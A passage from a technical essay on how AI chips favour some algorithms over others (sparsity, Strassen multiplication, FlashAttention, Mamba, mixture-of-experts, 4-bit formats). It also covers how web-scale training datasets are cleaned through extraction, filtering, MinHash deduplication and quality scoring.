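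The ordinary cores have to do this decoding, because tensor cores only accept full blocks or the fixed pattern of two zeros in every four. Gao and colleagues make a similar point about training. Fast multiplication programs move whole rectangular blocks into fast memory and multiply pieces of up to 128 × 256 numbers at a time, and scattered zeros disrupt this process. A program can instead do all its arithmetic on the ordinary cores, but on an H100 these perform about 67 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers, a fifteenth of the tensor cores' 16-bit speed. The program would have to skip more than 93% of the arithmetic to finish as quickly as it would on the tensor cores.

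Lu and colleagues found that when half the weights are zero, no existing GPU program for irregular sparse matrices could beat ordinary dense multiplication on an H100. They then wrote a faster program that puts most of the non-zero weights into the two-in-four pattern, moves a further 18% or so into slots that the pattern leaves empty, and handles the last 1% separately. It is faster than dense multiplication when the model is generating 16 or 32 answers at once, because memory is then the limit and the compressed weights take less time to fetch. Dense multiplication is still faster when the model is processing a long prompt, because arithmetic is then the limit.

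Even regular patterns of zeros speed up computation only in some conditions. *SlideSparse* (2026) reports speeds for a small language model on Nvidia's A100. With two zeros in every four weights, the model's matrix multiplications ran 1.96 times as fast as the dense version on a batch of 16,384 tokens, but only 1.16 times as fast on a batch of 64. With two zeros in every eight weights, they ran 1.39 times as fast on the large batch but were slower than the dense version on the small one, at 0.81 times its speed.

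Chips run sparse layers faster when the zeros are grouped in larger blocks. *Learning Structured Sparsity for Large Models* (2026) tested layers that combined a small dense part with a sparse part in which only 5% of the weights were non-zero. These layers ran 1.49 times as fast as a dense layer when the non-zero weights came in 16 × 16 blocks, and 2.33 times as fast with 64 × 64 blocks. Reaching these speeds took a specially written program, because PyTorch's standard routine for such blocks was slower than dense multiplication at every block size.

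*Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026), however, describes H100 programs that exploit irregular zeros in both training and use. These zeros are among the values passing through the network rather than among its weights.

### Fast matrix multiplication

Even for matrix multiplication, the algorithm with the fewest operations is often not the fastest. If we cut each matrix into four blocks, the ordinary method multiplies eight pairs of blocks. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs only seven block multiplications, but more additions and subtractions. Applying it repeatedly to smaller blocks makes the number of operations for n × n matrices grow as about n<sup>2.81</sup> instead of n<sup>3</sup>.

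One round of Strassen's method removes an eighth of the multiplication, the work the chip does best. The extra additions have very low arithmetic intensity, and the program may also have to write intermediate results to main memory and read them back. According to *Strassen Multisystolic Array Hardware Architectures* (2025), the method needs fewer operations than ordinary multiplication of n × n matrices once n reaches 16, but earlier CPU and GPU versions became faster only once n reached somewhere between about 900 and 20,000.

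Zhu and colleagues derive a formula for the break-even point. For one round of Strassen's method on square matrices of 16-bit numbers, it gives an n of about 1,900 on the H20 and about 15,000 on the H100. The H100's figure is higher because its multiplication is much faster relative to its memory.

Their software combines several of the steps to access memory less often, and it reverts to the ordinary method when the formula predicts no gain. Across several chips and number formats, it outperformed the best standard libraries by about 8% to 18% on average. Whole models processed their prompts 11% to 18% faster. These gains are useful, but the GPU tests used setups that favour Strassen-type methods, namely the H20 and the A100 with slow 32-bit arithmetic. These methods also tend to lose some numerical precision.

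Mathematicians have been improving on Strassen's exponent for decades. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the smallest power of n at which the number of operations can grow for very large n-by-n matrices. It can't be below 2, since the answer alone has n<sup>2</sup> entries, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2. By 2024 the best known method had reached about 2.371. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, reports that OpenAI lowered this to 9/4, or 2.25, in October 2026 and released a proof in November that no method can do better. OpenAI also put the result into a form that Lean, a proof-checking program, can verify.

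The new method has no practical form so far. OpenAI's October proof showed that suitable algorithms exist but did not construct one. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, constructed one, but he calls it "galactic", meaning that it would be useful only for impractically large matrices. It packs several products of polynomials into fewer multiplications, obtaining c + 2 products from c multiplications. The exponent approaches 9/4 only when c is very large, but the relative gain is then tiny. Pass therefore has to repeat the packing many times to build up the gain, and each repetition makes the smallest problem on which the method works much larger.

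An exponent leaves out the constant in front, so it is a poor guide to speed at ordinary matrix sizes. A method that needed a million times n<sup>9/4</sup> operations would beat one that needed n<sup>3</sup> only when n passed 100 million, and a single matrix of that size would fill 20,000 terabytes. Maier likewise expects no change to practical computing.

The theorem does not rule out better practical methods either. Its lower bound for multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices is 67 million multiplications, about a thousandth of what the ordinary method uses. Memory limits the speedup much more tightly, because the chip must still read both matrices and write the answer. At this size, no algorithm could be more than 37 times faster than the ordinary method on the H20, or about five times faster on the H100.

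### Capsule networks and missing kernels

Capsule networks ran badly because of both the chips and the available software. Each neuron in an ordinary network outputs one number, while a capsule outputs a small group of numbers that can describe an object's position and angle as well as whether it is present. Combining capsules involves many small matrix products, which no existing kernel (a program that carries out one operation on an accelerator) computed efficiently.

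Paul Barham and Michael Isard explain in *Machine learning systems are stuck in a rut* why this was hard to fix. Even a standard convolution is difficult to run well on an accelerator, and capsules add several more dimensions to it. Software teams therefore put most of their effort into tuning a few common kernels. A researcher with a new operation could have a compiler generate a kernel, but the results were unreliable. In one test on an ordinary two-dimensional convolution, which is much simpler than a capsule layer, the compiled kernel was still about eight times too slow after an hour of automatic search.

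In another case, a compiler took about 17 minutes to generate code that beat a hand-written GPU program. That is acceptable for one kernel, but a whole network may need many kernels, and a researcher who changes the design may have to start again.

The best workaround was to build capsules out of operations that TensorFlow and PyTorch, the main programming libraries for neural networks, already supported. Each operation required its data in a particular order, and the constant copying and rearranging between operations caused the hundredfold excess in data movement. Moving a hundred times as much data would reduce an operation's intensity from 1,000 to 10. Under the roofline bound, its maximum speed would then fall from 100% of peak to 27% on the H20 and 3% on the H100.

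Barham and Isard argue that this situation reinforces itself. Chips run large, highly tuned kernels best, so people design programming languages with those kernels as the basic building blocks, which leaves little demand for anything more flexible. Barham and Isard complain that engineers keep improving performance on five-year-old benchmarks while new ideas get harder to try.

### Moving code between chips

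In *The Grand Illusion* (2023), Mince, Dinh and colleagues, including Hooker, tried to measure how hard it is to switch to a different chip. They studied TensorFlow, PyTorch and Google's newer library JAX, and counted how often each function appeared in CodeParrot-clean, a large deduplicated collection of Python files. From each library they took the 20 most-used functions and five random ones from each tenth of the popularity ranking, which left 63 to 65 functions per library after some exclusions. They ran the library's own tests for each function on a GPU (Nvidia's T4) and a TPU (Google's v3-8).

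| Library | Failed partly on GPU | Failed wholly on GPU | Failed partly on TPU | Failed wholly on TPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 8% | 14% | 15% | 14% |
| PyTorch | 3% | 5% | 27% | 17% |
| JAX | 0% | 2% | 0% | 3% |

On the TPU, 44% of the PyTorch functions failed at least one test. Popular functions did no better, with a 46% failure rate among the top 20. With only 63 functions, the margin of error is around 12 percentage points, but the difference from JAX is far larger. JAX ran well on the same TPU, so software must have caused most of PyTorch's failures. Google designed JAX with TPUs in mind, while PyTorch added support for them later.

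The most common cause of failure overall was that nobody had written the function for that chip. But a function that failed a test could still be usable. About a fifth of the TensorFlow and PyTorch failures on the TPU occurred because its less precise number format gave answers too far from those the tests expected.

Functions that did work were often much slower. All 43 PyTorch functions that the team could compare took longer on the TPU, and 81% took more than ten times as long. One sorting function slowed the most, from 0.16 to 948 milliseconds, or about 6,000 times as long. Convolution took only 1.5 times as long. With JAX, however, 92% of functions were faster on the TPU.

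These slowdowns are probably larger than a typical user would see. The tests were short, so one-off delays such as moving data to the TPU or recompiling the program could take up most of the time. In a training run that lasts for weeks, they would take up a much smaller share. Mince and colleagues acknowledge that their tests differ from normal training in this way.

The tests also used old software, PyTorch 1.12 and TensorFlow 2.11 from 2022 and a version of JAX from early 2023, so the 44% should not be read as a current figure. Work from 2026 shows only part of what has changed since. Zhu and colleagues used newer compilers to generate their multiplication programs from a common template for Nvidia GPUs and for Intel, AMD and ARM processors, but not for TPUs. Writing each version by hand would have been impractical, because they estimate that there are millions of possible combinations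 of algorithm, chip, number format and settings. The slow PyTorch routine in *Learning Structured Sparsity for Large Models* was still a beta version in 2026, which suggests that researchers who need a less common operation may still have to write it themselves.

### Slow ideas and poor ideas

A researcher whose function fails on a TPU can often use a GPU instead, so the obstacles Mince and colleagues measured are not proof that the field has lost a good idea.

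Capsule networks are a doubtful example of an idea lost because it ran badly on AI chips. Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton introduced the design in 2017 and tested it on images small enough that its slowness didn't matter much. It was better than a convolutional network at separating overlapping digits. But on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, its error rate was 10.6%, when the best convolutional networks were already below 4%. Better kernels would not have made this version competitive, though they would have let more people work on the design, and those people might have improved it.

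The two-in-four pattern is better evidence that chips can favour the worse of two options. Lu and colleagues compare versions of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model by perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token (lower is better). The full model scored 5.47. With half the weights removed in an irregular pattern, the better of two pruning methods scored 6.88. With half removed in the two-in-four pattern that tensor cores support, it scored 11.3. A developer who wants the chip's built-in speedup therefore has to accept a much worse model, unless further training repairs the damage. Both pruned versions were worse than the full model, so this does not show that sparse networks are better than dense ones in general.

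Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg worry most about ideas that nobody tries. Researchers have learned to restate almost any problem as a series of matrix multiplications, because this lets them use software that has been tuned for decades. A method that is hard to restate this way may never get a fair test. They also give the counterargument that when everyone uses the same kind of hardware, improvements to it help everyone, and ideas compete on more equal terms.

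One partial remedy is to compare new methods by the number of operations they need as well as the time they take. If a slow method gives better results than its rivals for the same number of operations, and keeps doing so as models get larger, it may be worth writing better kernels or even designing a chip for it. If its results are worse on that measure too, faster hardware is unlikely to make it competitive. But counting operations makes methods that do little arithmetic and move a lot of data look more efficient than they are, because moving data takes time and energy on any chip.

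## Can an algorithm be rewritten to fit the chip?

The best reply to the hardware argument is that people can often rewrite an algorithm. Many calculations have an equivalent or nearly equivalent form that makes better use of a GPU, so an idea that runs badly at first may run well once someone finds that form. Attention, the operation at the centre of the transformer, is the clearest example.

### FlashAttention

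Attention lets each token in a passage collect information from the others. The network computes three lists of numbers for every token, called its query, key and value. It multiplies each token's query by every key to get scores, so a passage of n tokens has n × n scores. A function called softmax turns each token's n scores into weights by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. The output for each token is the weighted average of the values.

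The usual program wrote the whole table of scores to main memory, read it back to apply softmax, wrote out the weights, and read those back to average the values. With 1,024 tokens and 64 numbers in each query, key and value, the table takes up 2.1 megabytes, so these four transfers move 8.4 megabytes, while the inputs and final result take up only 0.5. At 8,192 tokens, the transfers move 537 megabytes, compared with 4.2 for the inputs and result.

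Many researchers tried to speed up attention with approximations that needed fewer operations. Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *FlashAttention*, point out that many of these were no faster in practice because they did little to reduce memory traffic. FlashAttention computes attention exactly but never writes the full table of scores to main memory. It loads a block of queries, keys and values into the chip's small fast memory, computes the scores for that block, adds their contribution to running totals, and discards the scores.

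Softmax divides by a sum over the whole row, but a program can still process the row in blocks by dividing only at the end. Suppose the first block has two tokens whose exponentials are 1 and 3 and whose values are 10 and 20. The program records a total weight of 4 and a weighted sum of 70. The next block has one token with an exponential of 4 and a value of 30, which brings the totals to 8 and 190. The answer is 190/8 = 23.75, the same as processing the whole row at once.

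The exponential of a large score can exceed the largest number the chip can store, so the program subtracts the largest score so far, m, from every score before taking exponentials. If a later block contains a larger score, m′, the program multiplies both running totals by e<sup>m − m′</sup> and continues.

Training also uses the table a second time, to work out how to correct the weights. FlashAttention recomputes the table instead of storing it. In a test with a medium-sized GPT-2 model on an A100, this meant about 13% more arithmetic, but memory traffic fell from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and the time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds.

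FlashAttention produces the same output as standard attention, apart from rounding. It also made transformers more capable, because longer passages became practical to process. In the Path-X test, a model reads an image as a sequence of 16,384 pixels and decides whether a path connects two points. With FlashAttention, a transformer beat chance on this test for the first time, scoring 61.4% where guessing would score 50%.

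Engineers have had to redesign FlashAttention for each new generation of chips. The second version, from 2023, reached about 70% of the A100's peak speed but only 35–40% of the H100's, so a third followed in 2024. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest version, for Nvidia's B200. The B200's tensor cores do twice as much per clock cycle as the H100's, but its circuits for exponentials are no faster. For a block of 128 × 128 scores, with 128 numbers in each query, key and value, the matrix multiplications take 2,048 cycles on an H100 and 1,024 on a B200. The exponentials take 1,024 cycles on both, so on the B200 they take as long as the multiplications. FlashAttention-4 therefore calculates some of the exponentials on the ordinary cores, using a polynomial approximation, and reaches up to 71% of the chip's peak speed.

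*Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) has since reported a further average gain of 7.3%. Further gains on the same chip will probably be small too. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) argues that such optimisations always have a limit, since no program can use more than 100% of a chip. A program already using 71% of the chip can become at most 1.4 times faster unless it does less arithmetic.

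### State-space models

FlashAttention changed only the order of the calculation. Recurrent networks needed bigger changes, because each step has to wait for the previous one. State-space models are recurrent networks with a simpler update rule:

h<sub>t</sub> = A h<sub>t−1</sub> + B x<sub>t</sub>,  y<sub>t</sub> = C h<sub>t</sub>

Here x<sub>t</sub> is the input at step t, y<sub>t</sub> is the output, and h<sub>t</sub> is the state, a fixed-size summary of the inputs so far. A, B and C are matrices. Older recurrent networks, such as the LSTM of 1997, also apply a nonlinear function at each step. Without that function, the output is a weighted sum of past inputs, with weights CB, CAB, CA<sup>2</sup>B and so on.

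Gu, Goel and Ré (2021), in *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces*, used this fact to train a model called S4. They considered the step-by-step form impractical on modern hardware, so they computed the weights in advance and applied them to all positions at once, as a convolution. They also found a more efficient way to compute the weights, which made S4 up to 30 times faster than its predecessor and let it use up to 400 times less memory. S4 performed no worse than that predecessor and scored 88% on Path-X.

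However, the convolution works only if A, B and C are the same for every token, so S4 cannot keep or discard information based on the current token. This is a serious handicap with language. Gu and Dao (2023) write in *Mamba* that every earlier model of this family had this restriction for the sake of speed. In Mamba, B, C and the rate at which the state fades depend on the current token.

That rules out the convolution, so Mamba uses a scan. If one step multiplies h by a<sub>1</sub> and adds b<sub>1</sub>, and the next multiplies the result by a<sub>2</sub> and adds b<sub>2</sub>, the two together turn h into a<sub>2</sub>a<sub>1</sub>h + (a<sub>2</sub>b<sub>1</sub> + b<sub>2</sub>), which has the same form as a single step. The chip can therefore merge neighbouring pairs of steps in parallel, then merge the results in the same way, and process 4,096 tokens in about 12 rounds. As in FlashAttention,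 the program keeps the bulky intermediate results in fast memory. Here better software allowed a more expressive model, and a Mamba model with about 3 billion parameters matched transformers twice its size.

The scan still made no use of tensor cores. *Transformers are SSMs* (Dao and Gu, 2024) introduced Mamba-2, in which A is a single number multiplied by the identity matrix, so the whole state fades at the same rate. With this restriction, most of the calculation becomes matrix multiplication, much like attention without the softmax. The new layer ran two to eight times faster and could have a state eight times as large. Dao and Gu acknowledge that the change slightly reduces the model's expressive power.

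These models cannot solve some simple problems, such as parity, the question of whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. A network could solve it by reversing the sign of its state at every 1, but Mamba-2 multiplies its state by a number between 0 and 1, which can shrink the state but never reverse its sign. In *Mamba-3*, Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026) restored this ability by letting the state rotate, since half a turn reverses the sign. They found that rotating B and C instead has the same effect, so the fast matrix form still works. Mamba-3 solved arithmetic tasks of this kind almost perfectly, while Mamba-2 did no better than guessing.

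Mamba-3 also makes better use of the chip when generating text. Earlier versions did about 2.5 operations per byte, far below the roughly 295 needed to use an H100's full computing capacity. One variant of Mamba-3 does up to four times as much arithmetic on each state it fetches, in about the same time per token. With 1.5 billion parameters, it scored 2.2 percentage points higher than a transformer on average across several language tests. However, its training kernels are half as fast, and models of this size are far less capable than the best models.

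The field gave up an ability of nonlinear recurrent networks in exchange for parallel training. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) argues that S4 and Mamba, like transformers, cannot reliably track objects that are repeatedly shuffled, however they are trained. The proof depends on a standard conjecture in complexity theory. Nonlinear recurrent networks do not have this limit. According to *M²RNN* (2026), following chess moves and evaluating computer programs are at least as hard as tracking five shuffled objects. A transformer can get around the limit by writing out intermediate steps, but that takes time.

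*ParaRNN* (2025) describes a way to train nonlinear networks in parallel too. The method starts with a guess at the states for all steps and replaces the nonlinear rule with a linear approximation around that guess. A scan solves the linear version, which gives a better guess, and the process repeats until the states settle. This was up to 665 times faster than going step by step. Adapted LSTMs and similar networks with 7 billion parameters then predicted text about as well as transformers and Mamba-2 models of similar size, but no better. This comes close to a direct test of the hardware argument, because the researchers supplied the missing tool and then tried the old idea again.

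State-space layers are now widely used, mostly alongside attention. *ReplaySSM* (Dao, 2026) lists Nemotron-3, Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear as models that combine them, typically with three to six state-space layers for each attention layer. In one Nemotron model, updating the states took more time than attention for passages of up to 100,000 tokens. The paper attributes this partly to engineers having spent far more effort on attention kernels. Its method stores recent inputs and writes the state to memory only occasionally, which made text generation up to 1.48 times faster without changing the output.

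### Grouping scattered work

Sparse models can also run faster if the program groups the useful work into blocks. A mixture-of-experts model replaces one large layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and a small network called a router chooses a few of them for each token. Neighbouring tokens often need different experts, so the program sorts the tokens by expert and then performs an ordinary dense multiplication for each group.

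This works only if the groups are large enough. DeepSeek-V3, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, chooses 8 of 256 experts for each token. In a batch of 4,096 tokens, each expert receives 128 tokens on average, and the chip does about 120 operations per byte. That is enough to keep an H20 busy and reach about 40% of an H100's peak speed. Fast Feedforward Networks use much the same idea with 4,096 tiny blocks. The same batch would give each block one token on average, and the chip would do only about one operation per byte.

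*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* puts the efficiency gain from mixture-of-experts at two- to threefold. Hardware still affects which experts the model uses. DeepSeek-V3 spreads its experts over many servers, and because sending data between servers is slow, each token can use experts on at most four of them. The router therefore sometimes skips an expert it would otherwise select.

Attention can also be sparse, since most tokens in a long passage have little bearing on any given token. Dao and colleagues wrote a version of FlashAttention that skips whole blocks of the table in a pattern fixed in advance, and it runs two to four times faster than the full version. In February 2025 DeepSeek published a method in which the model learns which blocks to read, and reported that it ran up to nine times as fast as full attention on passages of 64,000 tokens.

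DeepSeek's next design, from September 2025, selects 2,048 individual tokens instead of blocks. GPUs usually handle such scattered access badly, but here 128 parallel copies of the attention calculation share each stored token, so the chip does about 240 operations for every byte it fetches. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) also compresses each group of neighbouring tokens into a single entry before selecting. With groups of four tokens, a model that read 1,000 entries at a time would read 0.4% of the entries for a million-token passage. Unlike FlashAttention, these methods do not give the same answer as full attention. DeepSeek-V4 keeps some recent tokens in more detail to limit the loss.

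### Changing the chip instead

Chip designers can also adapt the hardware to the algorithm, and they have done so most of all in number formats. Neural networks tolerate imprecise arithmetic, and halving the bits in each number halves memory traffic and shrinks the multiplication circuits by more than half. Accelerators have gone from 32-bit numbers to 16, 8 and now 4. According to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026), Nvidia's new Rubin chip performs 50 quadrillion operations per second in a 4-bit format called NVFP4, compared with up to 10 quadrillion for its predecessor, Blackwell.

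Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so NVFP4 stores a shared scale factor for every 16 numbers. The largest value NVFP4 can represent is 6 times that factor. If one number in a group is 60, the factor has to be 10, and the smallest values available are 0, 5 and 10, so any number in the group below 2.5 becomes zero. With smaller groups, fewer numbers lose precision because of one unusually large number. *MpFA* (2026) reports that NVFP4 suits attention better than MXFP4, which uses groups of 32.

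DeepSeek ran into the limits of such formats when it trained V3 with 8-bit numbers on Nvidia's H800. The chip's tensor cores kept only about 14 bits of precision while adding up products, so DeepSeek's program had to move the partial sums to the ordinary cores after every 128 products. In 2025 the company publicly asked chip designers for more accurate addition, tensor cores that apply scale factors themselves, and separate circuits for communication, which had occupied 20 of the H800's 132 processing units. Nvidia had already announced built-in scale factors for Blackwell in 2024, so it may have been responding to what many customers wanted rather than to DeepSeek's requests.

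Other hardware changes help designs that are already popular. *FLAMIA* (2026) notes that the B300, a later Blackwell chip, computes exponentials twice as fast as the B200, which eases the bottleneck that FlashAttention-4 had to work around. NVIDIA (2026) says that training a mixture-of-experts model takes up to four times fewer Rubin chips than Blackwell chips. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) measured five times the performance per dollar on early samples running DeepSeek R1, a mixture-of-experts model. Much of that gain would come with any new generation of chips. Sparse weights have had less hardware support, apart from Nvidia's circuits for the two-in-four pattern.

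Developing a new chip for an unpopular algorithm has become more expensive. In 2020, Hooker gave figures of $30–80 million and two to three years. The consultancy International Business Strategies has since put the cost of designing a complex chip, including software and testing, at about $540 million for a 5-nanometre manufacturing process and $725 million for a 2-nanometre one. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2024 that developing Blackwell had cost roughly $10 billion. A chip on an older process can still cost only tens of millions, but it would have to compete with GPUs made on the newest.

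Lead times have not shortened much either. Nvidia announced the H100's generation in March 2022, Blackwell in March 2024 and the full Rubin platform in January 2026, and work on each began well before its predecessor went on sale. Outside programmers then need time to adapt. Together AI's *To Infinity and Beyond* (September 2026) describes a team of kernel specialists' first few days with Rubin's new instructions.

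The largest AI companies can afford these sums. If a special chip halved a company's computing costs, a $500 million design would pay for itself on computing that would otherwise have cost $1 billion. *Beyond Moore's Law* cites a scientific precedent in Anton, a 2008 machine that simulated molecules 500 times faster than the ordinary computers of its day. But molecular physics doesn't change, while AI models change every few months. A company would need good evidence that an algorithm will still be worth running in three years. That evidence usually comes from large experiments on existing chips, which may never be run if the algorithm performs badly on those chips.

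A flexible chip would reduce this risk. *SSM-RDU* (2025) proposes one whose circuits a programmer can rearrange and shows how to fit Mamba's scan onto it. But the extra wiring would leave less room for arithmetic circuits, as with chips for sparse networks.

### Which ideas get through

Rewriting works best when the parts of a calculation can be regrouped. Softmax totals can be built up block by block, and tokens can be sorted by expert, so attention and mixture-of-experts both fit the chip with little change. State-space models could merge their steps only because they had given up nonlinear updates, and Mamba-2 became faster by restricting those updates further. Sparse attention and 4-bit arithmetic accept some error in return for speed. Networks with irregularly scattered weights, or with thousands of tiny branches, have no similar regrouping so far, and most attempts to speed them up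 change the pattern of weights or branches. Capsule networks are harder to judge because few people have worked on better kernels for them.

The successes are also a biased sample. Successful rewritings become well-known papers, but failed attempts usually leave no record, so nobody knows what share of slow ideas could be made fast. The successes described here also relied heavily on very few people. Tri Dao is an author of the first and fourth versions of FlashAttention and of all three Mamba papers, and Albert Gu is an author of S4 and all three Mamba papers. If this kind of work were routine, it would probably not depend so much on two researchers. Some ideas may still be slow only because neither they nor the few others with similar skills have tried to rewrite them.

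## What does it take to clean a web-sized dataset?

Cleaning a web-sized dataset takes software that can judge billions of pages with very little computation per page. For *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) gathered all the text that Common Crawl had collected before 2023, a total of 200 billion documents and 240 trillion tokens. A token is about three-quarters of an English word on average, so a person reading 250 words a minute would need about six million working years to read it all.

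Having a language model read everything would also take a lot of compute. A model uses about two operations per parameter to read a token, a third of what it uses to train on one. Scoring 240 trillion tokens with a 7-billion-parameter model would take about 3.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, about 30 times what Li, Fang and colleagues needed to train a model of the same size on 2.6 trillion tokens. Developers therefore run the steps that need the least compute first, so that the more intensive ones have less text to process.

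### Extracting text and identifying the language

A web page arrives as HTML, which mixes the text with menus, advertisements and layout instructions. Common Crawl offers a plain-text version, but much of the clutter remains in it. Li, Fang and colleagues trained identical 1.4-billion-parameter models on text from three extraction programs and scored them on 22 tests, where 0 means guessing and 100 means perfect answers. Models trained on Common Crawl's own text scored 20.7, while those trained on text from two dedicated programs, resiliparse and trafilatura, scored 24.1 and 24.5. The team chose resiliparse because it was eight times faster than trafilatura.

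Extraction can also lose good text. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents an open model with 501 billion parameters, open-source extraction programs often corrupt or drop mathematics and code, so the company wrote its own. Filtering can reduce the benefit of better extraction. In *FLUX*'s (2026) comparisons, a newer pipeline had an advantage over DataComp-LM's immediately after extraction, but the advantage shrank considerably after strict filtering.

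PDF files need more work, because many are only pictures of pages. Reflection AI transcribed them with an image-reading model, which sometimes got stuck repeating text, especially on blank or blurred pages. The company had to train a separate detector, which caught 92% of the repetitions and over 99% of the severe ones.

The next program identifies the language of each page. This is usually fastText, a small classifier that estimates the probability of each language from the page's words and letter sequences. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company Hugging Face built a public dataset of 15 trillion tokens, keeping only pages that scored at least 0.65 for English. This step alone can remove most of the text. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, an English filter left 28% of the tokens in a sample of Common Crawl.

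### Filtering by rules

Rule-based filters measure simple properties of a page, such as its length or how often it repeats itself. Penedo and colleagues designed some of theirs by comparing a better and a worse version of the same crawl. They computed more than 50 statistics for both versions, found 16 possible rules, tested them by training models on the filtered text, and kept three. One removes pages where at most 12% of the lines end in punctuation, and the others target pages with repeated lines and pages with mostly very short lines. Together, the three removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average test score by about 1%.

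Filtering rules that work for ordinary prose can discard technical writing. One common rule rejects pages with too few alphabetic characters, which removes garbled text but also pages full of formulas. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the traditional rules would keep only 33% of the documents in a dataset built at the Chinese company Meituan. The team dropped five rules, loosened three and exempted mathematics, science and code, after which 87% of the documents passed.

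Reflection AI applied a standard set of filtering rules to its finished collections of mathematics, science and code from the web. The rules would have removed 80–88% of the tokens in each collection, or about 1.8 trillion in total. A laboratory that relied on these rules could easily conclude that the web contains little good technical writing.

### Finding near-copies

Exact copies are easy to find. A program converts each page into a short number called a hash and drops any page whose hash matches that of an earlier page. This step reduced CuraWeb from 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. But it misses near-copies, such as two copies of a news story with different dates, because their hashes differ. Finding those by comparing every pair among 200 billion documents would take about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> comparisons.

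MinHash finds similar pages without comparing every pair. The similarity s of two pages is the number of different five-word sequences they share, divided by the number of different sequences in the two together. For example, two versions of a 354-word news story that differ in ten scattered words each have 350 five-word sequences. Each changed word affects five of them, so the versions share 300 sequences and have 50 each of their own. Their similarity is 300/400 = 0.75.

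The program applies a hash function to every sequence on a page and records only the smallest result. The smallest result for the two pages together is equally likely to come from any of the 400 sequences. Both pages record the same number only if it comes from one of the 300 they share, so the numbers agree with probability s. The program repeats this with many hash functions and divides the results into b bands of r rows, with one number in each row. It treats two pages as copies if all r numbers agree in at least one band. This happens with probability

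P = 1 − (1 − s<sup>r</sup>)<sup>b</sup>

Penedo and colleagues used 14 bands of 8 rows. For the news story, all 8 numbers in a given band agree with probability 0.75<sup>8</sup>, or about 10%. The chance that no band fully agrees is about 23%, so the program finds the match 77% of the time. To find matches, the program only has to sort pages by the contents of each band, which puts matching pages side by side.

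More hash functions make the cut-off sharper, but they cost more to compute:

| Similarity | Chance of a match, 14 bands of 8 (112 hashes) | Chance of a match, 450 bands of 20 (9,000 hashes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.04% |
| 0.6 | 21% | 1.6% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 76% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 99.5% |
| 0.9 | 99.96% | Almost 100% |

Removing fewer copies can produce better training data. Penedo and colleagues first removed near-copies across all 96 of their crawls, starting with the newest, which left 4 trillion tokens. Models trained on the result were hardly better than models trained on the original text. In one crawl from 2013, the 10% of text that remained was worse than the 90% that had been removed, with more advertisements and lists of keywords. One plausible reason is that good pages tend to stay online and reappear in later crawls. The team then removed copies only within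 each crawl, which left 20 trillion tokens and gave better results.

Reflection AI still removes copies across its whole collection, but it ranks them by source and quality and keeps the best. It then scores pages for quality, which probably deals with much of the junk that Penedo and colleagues found.

MinHash also misses pages that follow the same template but contain different details, such as salary calculators for every US state. Li, Zhou and colleagues found groups of hundreds of thousands of such pages. They searched for these pages with a model that represents each page's meaning as a list of numbers, but even among the pairs it rated most similar, 37.5% were not duplicates. Requiring several matches before deleting a page reduced that to 28%.

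### Scoring pages with a model

Rules and deduplication leave many pages that are grammatical and original but of little use. Finding the useful ones requires assessing what each page says. Penedo and colleagues had Llama-3-70B, a large language model, rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They then trained a much smaller model to predict these ratings and ran it on all 15 trillion tokens, which took 6,000 H100 GPU-hours, or about $12,000 at $2 an hour. Running the large model on everything would have taken roughly 1.5 million GPU-hours, assuming it used 40% of the chips' top speed. The pages rated 3 or higher became FineWeb-Edu, a dataset of 1.3 trillion tokens.

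Even a small scorer takes too much computation to use at the start of a pipeline. Li, Zhou and colleagues trained a 300-million-parameter scorer on GPT-4o's ratings of 500,000 documents. Running a model of that size on the full 240 trillion tokens would take about 1.3 times as much computation as training the 7-billion-parameter model.

FastText classifiers need the least computation of any scorer, only a few hundred operations per word. Li, Fang and colleagues compared one with several more elaborate methods, including asking a language model whether each page was useful. The fastText classifier gave the best results, with a score of 30.2 against 28.6 for the language model and 27.5 with no scoring. But the results depended heavily on the examples of good writing used to train the classifier. In a test with larger models, training it on answers to instructions and popular posts from a Reddit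 forum for simple explanations led to a score of 41.0, compared with 35.7 for Wikipedia articles. The team also found that human ratings of quality were of limited use for choosing training data.

A small scorer learns the preferences of the people or models that rated its training examples and applies them to the whole web. The FineWeb-Edu scorer favours pages about education and history over those about business, film and travel. Models trained on its selection were better at predicting Wikipedia and academic papers but worse at predicting ordinary web pages.

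Reflection AI tested two public quality scorers and its own on a small set of difficult pages, such as well-written ones about taboo subjects. The FineWeb-Edu scorer rated a good page above a bad one 52% of the time, barely better than chance. DataComp-LM's scorer did so 65% of the time and Reflection AI's 91%, though the company had chosen both the pages and the definition of quality. The more convincing evidence is that models trained on pages selected by Reflection AI's scorer needed about a quarter less computation to match models trained on pages selected by DataComp-LM's.

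The company's figures also show how much text each step removes. The table gives trillions of tokens, leaving out text in other languages.

| Type of web page | Before | After removing copies | After rules | After scoring | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General English | 100.8 | 47.0 | 14.9 | 6.7 | 7% |
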